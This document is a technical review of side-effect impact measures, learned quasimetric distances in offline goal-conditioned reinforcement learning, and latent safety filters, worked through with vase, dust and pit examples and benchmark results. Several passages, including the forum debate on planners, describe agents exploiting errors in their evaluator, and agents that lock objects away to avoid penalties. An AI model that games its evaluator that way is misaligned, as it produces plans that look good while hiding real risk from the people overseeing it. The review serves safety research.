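Changing less of the world did not help the animals. In a test based on robots that paint floor tiles, the plan that changed the fewest facts made 2 changes instead of 6 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan left open. The planner that protected goals blocked none in the other eleven problems. However, ordinary plans also blocked none in seven of those eleven, so the evidence for a large benefit comes from only a few cases.

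A goal can become much harder to reach while remaining possible. If the oil turned the beaver's 5-step walk into a 50-step one, the score wouldn't change, although Klassen and colleagues note that costs could be added to the definition. A second score penalizes the robot for making another agent's plan fail, even if that agent can still reach its goal another way. Their method assumes that the other agents act only after the robot has finished, and it considers only what they can do at that moment, not the sequences of goals they might pursue later.

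In the example of the robot and the vase, this repair works if someone has a goal that involves the vase. The designers could list "the owner puts flowers in the vase" with a weight of 5 steps, and the robot would take the detour. But they would again be specifying how much the vase matters, this time through someone else's goal. Listing every possible goal would avoid that choice, but the robot would then also protect a burglar's ability to empty the safe.

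### Whether a measure of impact can be free of values

These measures would be most useful if designers could apply them without saying what people care about. But only a tiny fraction of physical changes matter to people.

Suppose the robot scuffs one patch of dust with each step and can't restore it. A designer who wants to be impartial uses attainable utility preservation with 21 reward functions: one for keeping each of the 20 patches on the two routes undisturbed, and one for keeping the vase whole. The path past the vase ruins 8 patches and the vase, for a penalty of 9/21. The detour ruins 12 patches, for a penalty of 12/21. The path past the vase is shorter and has the lower penalty, so no value of β makes the robot take the detour.

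Contributors to the forum thread *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* raise the same problem, using heat and air molecules as examples. One suggests that an agent that can't perceive air molecules will ignore them, as people do. But people can't perceive some poisonous gases either, so matching the agent's senses to ours would hide some dangers from it. This contributor concludes that a useful measure probably can't be completely independent of human values.

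Another contributor is more pessimistic, arguing that an impact measure would work only if the agent described the world much as people do when they judge how good it is. Teaching it that description might take as much human input as teaching it human values, and designers who had taught it human values could skip the impact measure. The thread also discusses effects that nobody can foresee. For example, taking a different route to work may change which people are born. Penalizing an agent for all such effects would leave it unable to act, but an agent that ignored them might cause them deliberately.

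The best defence of the measure is that, although it is not value-free, it needs less information than a full account of human values. To protect the vase, the designers have to specify that its condition matters, but not how much better a whole vase is than a broken one in every circumstance. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, which an agent could learn from human feedback. In the dust example, a weight of 5 on the vase and 1 on each patch would give the detour the lower penalty.

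An agent may be able to get some of this information from the state in which it finds the world. The contributor who conceded the point about values also mentions a method that infers what people care about in this way. If an intact vase stands where people walk every day, they have probably been taking care not to break it. Krakovna and colleagues expect an agent using this method to interfere with other people's actions, as in the sushi test, because the method uses the starting state as its baseline.

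*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) puts a lower limit on how much information about people's true values an agent's objective must contain for the agent to find a safe outcome that it can bring about. Requiring that the agent can bring the outcome about raises this limit a great deal. If each safe outcome has a 1% chance of being attainable, the agent needs to know of about 100 safe outcomes before it can expect to find one that is attainable. Impact measures have an advantage because doing nothing is always attainable and often safe, but designers need to know about cases like the winding road, where doing nothing is unsafe.

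Rohin Shah, quoted in the thread, thinks it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. A penalty so large that the robot never moves meets the first two conditions. The dust example supports Shah's view, since under an impartial measure any β large enough to protect the vase would also keep the robot from walking anywhere.

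TurnTrout proposed *whitelisting*, which makes the values explicit in a list of permitted changes. The agent divides the world into objects and assigns probabilities to what each one might be. When it acts, it receives a penalty proportional to how much these probabilities shift, unless the change is on the list. The agent can learn the list from examples of acceptable behaviour. Each entry has a direction, so the list can permit "broken vase becomes whole vase" without permitting the reverse. Someone would have to add scuffed dust to the list, but only once.

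TurnTrout tested whitelisting in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where agents earned rewards for reaching a goal quickly. With reasonable levels of sensor noise, the agent with a whitelist completed every world without a side effect, while an ordinary Q-learning agent broke more than 80 vases. The worlds were simple, and their objects fell into the clear categories that the method most depends on.

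A whitelist fails more safely than a list of don't-disturb conditions. If the designers forget the vase, a robot with don't-disturb conditions may break it, but one with a whitelist leaves it alone. A whitelist that omits something harmless only makes the robot do less than it could.

Some harms go unpenalized because of what counts as an object. Wiping a hard drive with a magnet incurs no penalty, because the drive is still a drive. An agent that comes to see a floor as a collection of tiles may no longer count removing a tile as a change to the floor. TurnTrout also found that such agents are "clingy". They are penalized for changes that other people cause, so they have a reason to prevent those changes, perhaps by locking objects away.

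Most of these methods have been used only in small simulated worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because the measures require the agent to observe the state of the world, and such agents work in open-ended settings that nobody can observe completely. Klassen and colleagues' method has a similar limit, since it can protect only what the planner's model describes.

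## Whether a learned distance can be trusted near danger

An exact distance is computed from a model that includes the pit, so it puts the pit infinitely far from the door. Most robots have no such model and must learn a distance from recordings of earlier trips. These recordings tend to be scarcest where a mistake would be worst, so a learned distance can be accurate in most of a building but badly wrong at the edge of a pit.

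### Learning a distance from single steps

In quasimetric reinforcement learning, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, the recordings consist of single steps, each with a state s, the next state s′ and the cost of the step. The structure of the neural network guarantees the triangle inequality whatever its weights are. Training keeps the distance for every recorded step at or below that step's cost, while pushing randomly chosen pairs of states as far apart as possible:

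maximize the average of d(s, g), subject to d(s, s′) ≤ cost for every recorded step.

Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects stop when the shortest chain is taut, so the gap between them equals that chain's length. If the recordings cover only the detour, its 12 single steps cap the distance from the start to the door at 12, by the triangle inequality, and the outward push raises it to exactly 12. Recordings of the path past the vase would lower the cap to 8. The steps needn't come from the same trip, so the network can join the first half of Monday's trip to the second half of Tuesday's.

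With enough recordings and a flexible enough network, this provably recovers the true distances. A more realistic version of the theorem lets each recorded step exceed its cost by a small amount ε. With ε = 0.01, the learned value for a true distance of 12 is between 12.02 and 12.12 for nearly all pairs of states. The theorem doesn't specify which pairs are exceptions, so they could all be beside the pit.

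The working program enforces an even weaker condition, because it limits only the average squared excess over all recorded steps. If that limit is 0.01, the learned distance can be 10 steps too long for one recorded step in 10,000, provided the rest are exact. Such an error usually makes the robot more cautious, but if the rare step leads through an emergency exit, the error sends the robot away from the exit.

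### Connections that nobody recorded

Training makes the distance between two states as large as the recordings allow. If no recorded robot has jumped the pit, its two sides should be as far apart as the walk around it, which favours caution. This would hold exactly if the method stored a separate number for every pair of states, but a neural network also estimates distances for pairs missing from its data, so it may not hold in practice.

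Wang and colleagues' hill-driving experiment shows roughly how much a learned distance can fill in beyond its training data. The car's position and speed made up 160 × 160 = 25,600 states, and the recordings came from a car that drove at random. The best possible driving using only the recorded transitions scored 69 for reaching the hilltop and 76 for reaching nine varied goals, while the learned distance scored 96 and 86. The network most likely inferred usable connections that were missing from the recordings. On the hill those connections were mostly real, but beside a pit the same kind of inference could wrongly connect the near edge to the far one.

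The structure of the network affects how often this goes wrong. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, mapped the values that different methods learned in a maze. With an ordinary network, places across a wall from the goal were valued as if they were close to it. Wang and colleagues' method, which uses a quasimetric network, did not make this error. When Kang and colleagues swapped the networks, the quasimetric network reduced the error under the other training method, and Wang and colleagues' training became unstable with the ordinary network. Kang and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to the network's structure rather than to pushing states apart during training.

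This is encouraging for pits as well as walls, though the evidence comes from maps of a single maze. The quasimetric method did badly outside mazes. It succeeded 5% of the time at moving one cube with a robot arm, compared with 83% for Kang and colleagues' method.

That newer method includes a smoothing penalty that could distort the values near a pit. The penalty applies when the network gives two consecutive recorded states values that differ by more than a threshold of a little over one step. It raised success in a giant maze from 35% to 95%. But suppose γ is 0.99, each step gives a reward of −1, and a recording includes a fall into a pit from a square five steps from the door. The square should have a value of about −4.9 and the pit a value of −100. The smoothing penalizes this correct difference of about 95 and pushes the two values together. The harm depends on the weight of the penalty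 and how often falls occur in the recordings.

### Steps that cannot be undone

Many learned representations map each state to a point and measure the straight-line distance between points. That distance is the same in both directions, so after one recorded fall, the pit appears as easy to leave as to enter. Recording more falls doesn't help, because training on them also keeps the points for the edge and the pit close together.

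A quasimetric network can learn from the same recording without this mistake. The recorded fall limits the distance into the pit to at most 1, but no recording limits the distance out, so training can push that distance up. It will level off at a large finite value, partly because Wang and colleagues give less weight to distances that are already large. Kang and colleagues allow for direction differently, using one network for the current state and another for the goal. The pit floor then has one point as a starting state and another as a goal, so the distances into and out of the pit can differ.

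### One lucky crossing

Wang and colleagues derive their method for worlds in which an action always has the same result. Suppose a robot on the ledge has recorded 100 crossings, and 5 of them ended in the pit. The 95 successes cap the distance from the start to the door at 6, while the falls cap only the distance to the pit. Because every constraint is an upper limit, no recording of a fall can raise the distance to the door. The method therefore counts the crossing as 6 steps, and would still do so if 99 of the 100 crossings had ended in the pit. If the method limits only the average excess over the caps, the distance can rise slightly when successes are very rare, but on this ledge they are common.

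Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual Advantage Fields* that a recorded transition is only one sample of an action's possible results, while judging the action requires an average over all of them. They train a network to predict the average change each action causes.

A distance can also include the average directly. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, start with a distance based on how often the recorded robots went on to reach each goal. They then train the network to satisfy two further conditions. Writing (s, a) for "in state s, having chosen action a", these are

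d(s, (s, a)) = 0, and

e^(−d((s, a), g)) = γ · (the average, over next states s′, of e^(−d(s′, g))).

The first condition sets the distance from a state to each action available there to zero. By the triangle inequality, the state is then no further from the goal than its best action is. The second condition accounts for chance by averaging e^(−d), which works like a discounted probability of success, over an action's possible outcomes. A fall contributes zero to this average, so the risk of falling increases the action's distance from the goal.

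The method removes the error about luck, but the discount factor γ still determines how much risk the robot accepts, as it does with any discounted distance.

Myers and colleagues tested it on OGBench, a standard set of simulated goal-reaching tasks. Some of its mazes contain portals that send the robot to a randomly chosen exit. One of the exits is a dead end, so these mazes resemble the ledge fairly closely. The table gives success rates.

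| Portal maze | Myers and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Ordinary value learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving point, short recordings | 29.3% | 8.6% | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Four-legged robot, exploratory recordings | 49.6% | 2.3% | 32.0% | 2.4% |
| Four-legged robot using images, short recordings | 38.5% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 31.8% |

The chance-aware distance beat the deterministic one by a wide margin in all three mazes, but in the first it did worse than an ordinary value-learning method and slightly worse than a robot that imitated the recordings. A distance that accounts for chance correctly in theory evidently doesn't guarantee the best behaviour after training on limited data.

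### Recordings that contain no falls

No averaging method can account for an outcome that is missing from its data. If each crossing of a ledge has a 5% chance of a fall, 20 crossings will all succeed about 36% of the time, and it takes 59 crossings to have a 95% chance of recording at least one fall. At 95% confidence, 20 safe crossings are compatible with a risk as high as 14%. A distance network gives the ledge a single length, with no measure of this uncertainty.

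Collecting more recordings solves the problem only if falls have a fair chance of being included. Suppose a robot uploads its recordings only when it returns to its charger. A robot that falls into the pit never returns, so the engineers could collect a million crossings without a single fall. The hospital records that Fatemi and colleagues used were better in this respect, because they included patients who died.

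Myers and colleagues prove that their method converges to the best distance if the recordings cover every state and action. The survivors' recordings could meet that condition on the ledge, since they include every square and every move, but they never show a move resulting in a fall. A method that correctly averages the recorded results will therefore rate the ledge as perfectly safe.

Wang and colleagues suggest correcting a learned distance by having the agent test whether two states really are close when they look close but no recording connects them by a short path. This is sensible in most of a building. At a pit, however, the suspected short path leads over the edge, so the designers would need some other source of information about danger before they let the agent run the test.

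### Long routes

Most methods build long distances out of shorter estimates, so errors can accumulate along a route. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) shortens the chain of estimates behind each long distance. The method halves a recorded trip repeatedly, down to single steps, and the network learns the short pieces before the long ones. With updates that span 64 steps, the estimate for a 2,048-step trip depends on a chain of 5 earlier estimates, compared with 31 for a standard method.

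This raised average success on five long tasks to 64%, from 55% for the best earlier method. Wang and colleagues' method averaged 1%. When Jeon and Lee changed the order of training to start with the long pieces, success in a giant maze fell from 93% to 18%.

Their method values a trip by multiplying the values of its two halves, which works for a recorded trip when nothing is random. They acknowledge that it generally fails when outcomes are random, because the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages. The method again treats a lucky crossing of the ledge as a six-step trip, without accounting for the risk of falling.

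In *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the distance from a state by looking at a randomly chosen later state on the same recorded trip. They built a maze 50% larger than the biggest in OGBench, and a robot may need 4,000 steps to reach its goal there. Of the four methods they compared in this maze, only theirs ever succeeded. Their method also controlled a real robot arm that had to put up to four objects in place in sequence, although each training recording contained at most one such task.

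Zheng and colleagues prove that in small worlds, if the recordings cover every action in every state, the learned behaviour has at least as high a discounted chance of reaching the goal as the recorded behaviour. If the recorded robots mostly took the detour, the improved robot could therefore take the ledge more often than they did.

### What the benchmarks count

OGBench mainly measures how often a robot reaches its goal. Dead ends in the portal mazes lower that success rate, but the rate doesn't distinguish a robot that got stuck from one that was too slow. Zheng and colleagues also measured how much of each task their real arm completed. Neither measure would show whether the arm knocked an object off the table along the way.

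Contact with walls is the closest these papers come to measuring harm. Yamada and colleagues measured the share of time steps in which a robot was touching a wall. The table shows their results for a four-legged robot in a large maze, with recordings of noisy exploration. The last two methods listed don't use quasimetrics.

| Method | Reached the goal | Time touching walls |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0% | 19% |
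| Giammarino and Qureshi | 9% | 11% |
| Yamada and colleagues | 83% | 1% |
| Value learning over longer time spans | 79% | 5% |
| Joining recordings in a graph | 92% | 5% |

The method with the highest success rate at reaching the goal touched walls five times as much as the runner-up. In another test, Yamada and colleagues put a car from a safety benchmark into the same mazes, but their main results for it are success rates.

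Touching a wall in these simulations doesn't damage the robot or the wall, and the robot can back away. Wall contact is a useful measure of how closely a robot follows the shape of the free space, but it gives little information about whether the robot would avoid a pit and none about whether it would avoid breaking a vase.

### Planners find the errors

Errors in a learned distance matter more once a planner searches for the plan that looks shortest. Suppose 1,000 plans all take 12 steps, and the learned distance estimates each plan's length with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 step. The estimates average 12, but the lowest will typically be about 8.8, so the planner will choose a plan that takes about 3.2 steps more than estimated.

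The expected error grows with the number of plans searched. It is about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100 and 4.9 with a million. A robot with four possible moves has roughly a million ten-step plans. These figures overstate the error for most real planners, because plans that use the same corridor share its errors.

Picking the plan with the shortest estimate does harm when errors are larger in dangerous places. If all the plans are equally good, the only effect is that the trip takes longer than estimated. Suppose there are 100 familiar plans that take 12 steps, with estimation errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 100 plans through a poorly recorded area that take 16 steps, with a standard deviation of 3. The best familiar plan will appear to take about 10.7 steps and the best unfamiliar one about 8.5. The planner will therefore choose the unfamiliar plan,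 which takes 16 steps even if nothing goes wrong.

Some of this selection happens during training. A common way to estimate a long distance is to try many waypoints and keep the one that gives the shortest total, which favours waypoints whose estimated distances are too short. Later estimates build on the error. Jeon and Lee instead always use the middle of a recorded trip as the waypoint. When they let the method choose among waypoints again, average success on ten tasks fell from 68% to 62%.

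The same effect comes up in a forum debate about agents that search for high-scoring plans. One side argues that an agent built to find whatever its evaluator scores highest will find plans that the evaluator scores too high. They think anyone is unlikely to build an evaluator that is robust to this, especially because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. A critic replied that planning is powerful and has no known safe substitute, so researchers will have to make it work with a better objective.

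The first side objected to designs in which the agent aims for a high score from the evaluator, since the designers must then defend the evaluator against the agent's own search. They didn't propose giving up planning. Another participant worried that agents that searched less thoroughly would lose out to competitors. The reply was that exhaustive search wastes computation and is fragile.

A robot that minimizes a learned distance fits the pattern that worries the first side. The arithmetic supports their claim that more search tends to find larger errors, but not the conclusion that such designs are hopeless. If the standard deviation is 0.1 steps, an error of 3.2 standard deviations is only about a third of a step. How serious the problem is depends on how large the errors are near danger, and the benchmarks don't measure that.

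Planners that pick intermediate targets can also choose states that don't exist. Suppose a network represents a state in which the robot is inside a wall, and wrongly puts it 1 step from the floor on each side. A planner looking for waypoints would tend to choose this state because it looks like a shortcut. In a quasimetric network, the error spreads even without a planner, because the triangle inequality caps the estimated distance between the two sides at 2 steps and shortens the estimate for every trip that could use the gap. The network relies on the same inequality to join separate trips into new routes. Designers can train another network to estimate whether a target is reachable and reject those that aren't, though that network will make errors too.

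### Distances inside a world model

A *world model* is a network that predicts what will happen after each action. DINO-WM, a world model from 2024, predicts features, the lists of numbers that a pretrained vision network uses to represent an image. To plan, it searches for actions whose predicted features are close to those of a goal image, as measured by squared difference. It needs no hand-written reward function or list of hazards.

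But these features mainly reflect what a scene looks like. A robot at the near edge of the pit, facing the door, may see almost the same picture as a robot on the far side. Its measured distance to the goal would then be small even though the walk there is long, just as straight-line distance is misleading inside a U-shaped wall.

Random outcomes cause a further error, which always makes the goal seem too close. A model that makes one prediction per action and is trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. In the ledge example, that average is a point 5% of the way from "across" to "in the pit", which may not correspond to any real situation. The straight-line distance from the average point to the goal is never more than the average of the distances from the possible outcomes.

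The distance from the average point to the goal can be much less than the average distance. Suppose a crossing has a 95% chance of ending "across", 3 units from the goal, and a 5% chance of ending "in the pit", 100 units away. The average distance is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 100 = 7.85. But if the two points lie on opposite sides of the goal, the average point is only 5 − 2.85 = 2.15 units from it. The risky crossing then looks better than one that is certain to succeed, which would end 3 units away.

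Zemtsov and colleagues' value function avoids this error. It multiplies the numbers that represent the state by the numbers that represent the goal and adds up the results, so the value of an average point equals the average of the points' values. Their network can therefore safely predict an average change.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the next representation, using their quasimetric to judge its predictions. If the predicted and actual next states are within δ of each other in both directions, the triangle inequality guarantees that their estimated distances to any goal, however distant, differ by at most δ. The guarantee is of little use on the ledge, because no single prediction can be close both to "across" and to a pit with no way out.

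The learned distance helped a planner in maze tests, where 100 is roughly the score of a hand-written controller. A planner that had the true dynamics of the maze but not the distance averaged 16 on the standard goals, and planning with the learned distance raised this to 51. A policy trained directly on the learned distance scored 142. The tests don't measure how much of the remaining gap comes from planners exploiting errors.

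More recent work shapes the representation so that distances in it reflect the number of steps between states instead of how similar the states look. Myers and colleagues did this in 2025 with their chance-aware quasimetric, as did Kang and colleagues in 2026 with separate networks for states and goals. On a task in which a robot arm rearranges a scene, Kang and colleagues' representation gave 88% success, while the quasimetric and symmetric alternatives they substituted for it stayed below 20%. Strictly enforcing the triangle inequality therefore does not always help training, even though the exact distance satisfies it. Both methods measure the effort of reaching the goal, so breaking something along the way would not increase the arm's distance from it.

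### Learning the failures separately

Latent safety filters use similar world models but represent danger separately. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy proposed them in 2025 for hazards that are difficult to define by position, such as a robot arm spilling the contents of a bag. They train a world model on recordings that include failures, then use labeled examples to train a classifier to recognize failure in the model's internal representation, so nobody has to define a spill by coordinates.

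Let ℓ(z) be the classifier's score for a representation z, positive if the situation is safe and negative if it is a failure. Let f(z, a) be the representation that the model predicts after action a. Leaving out a discount that helps with training, the safety value is

V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and [ the maximum, over all actions a, of V(f(z, a)) ].

This is the worst score the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose the robot is sliding across ice towards the pit and can't stop. It is still upright, so ℓ is +1, but every action leads to the pit, where ℓ is −1, so its safety value is −1. A filter checks each action that the robot's main controller proposes and substitutes a safer one if the proposed action would take the safety value below a threshold. The filter would stop the robot before it stepped onto the ice.

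The goal distance adds up costs along the best route to one place, while the safety value depends only on the worst moment and not on the goal. The safety value can distinguish a robot stuck in a cupboard from a broken one, which the distance to the door can't do. It can also protect a vase if somebody labels broken vases as failures. But it doesn't help the robot find the door, and a robot that never moved would satisfy it.

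The filter depends on its recordings as much as the distance does. A classifier needs examples of failure, and the survivors' recordings contain none. If the world model predicts only the usual result of crossing the ledge, the filter will not flag the crossing as unsafe. A later version from the same research group also counts a situation as unsafe when the world model is too uncertain about it. That should stop a robot at an edge that no robot has visited, but it may not keep the robot off a ledge that a thousand survivors have crossed, because the model's predictions there will be wrong but have low uncertainty.

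Search can find the filter's errors too. If a filter wrongly passes 1% of dangerous plans, about 10 out of 1,000 dangerous plans will get through. But the robot will only carry one out if the distance also makes that plan look short. If the two errors are independent, they are less likely to occur together than either is alone, but they may well not be independent when both networks learned from the same recordings.

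The papers on learned distances compare them with other ways of reaching goals, mostly by success rate, and none includes a safety filter. A direct test would train a quasimetric distance and a failure classifier on the same recordings, in a building with a risky ledge and a breakable object. It would compare the distance alone, the distance with penalties for falls and breakages in its step costs, and the distance with a safety filter. It would count falls, breakages and successes separately, and repeat the comparison with fewer and fewer falls in the recordings. A separate representation of danger should help most when the recordings contain some falls but too few to affect the learned distance much. If the recordings contain no falls, the filter might do no better than the distance alone on a well-travelled ledge.
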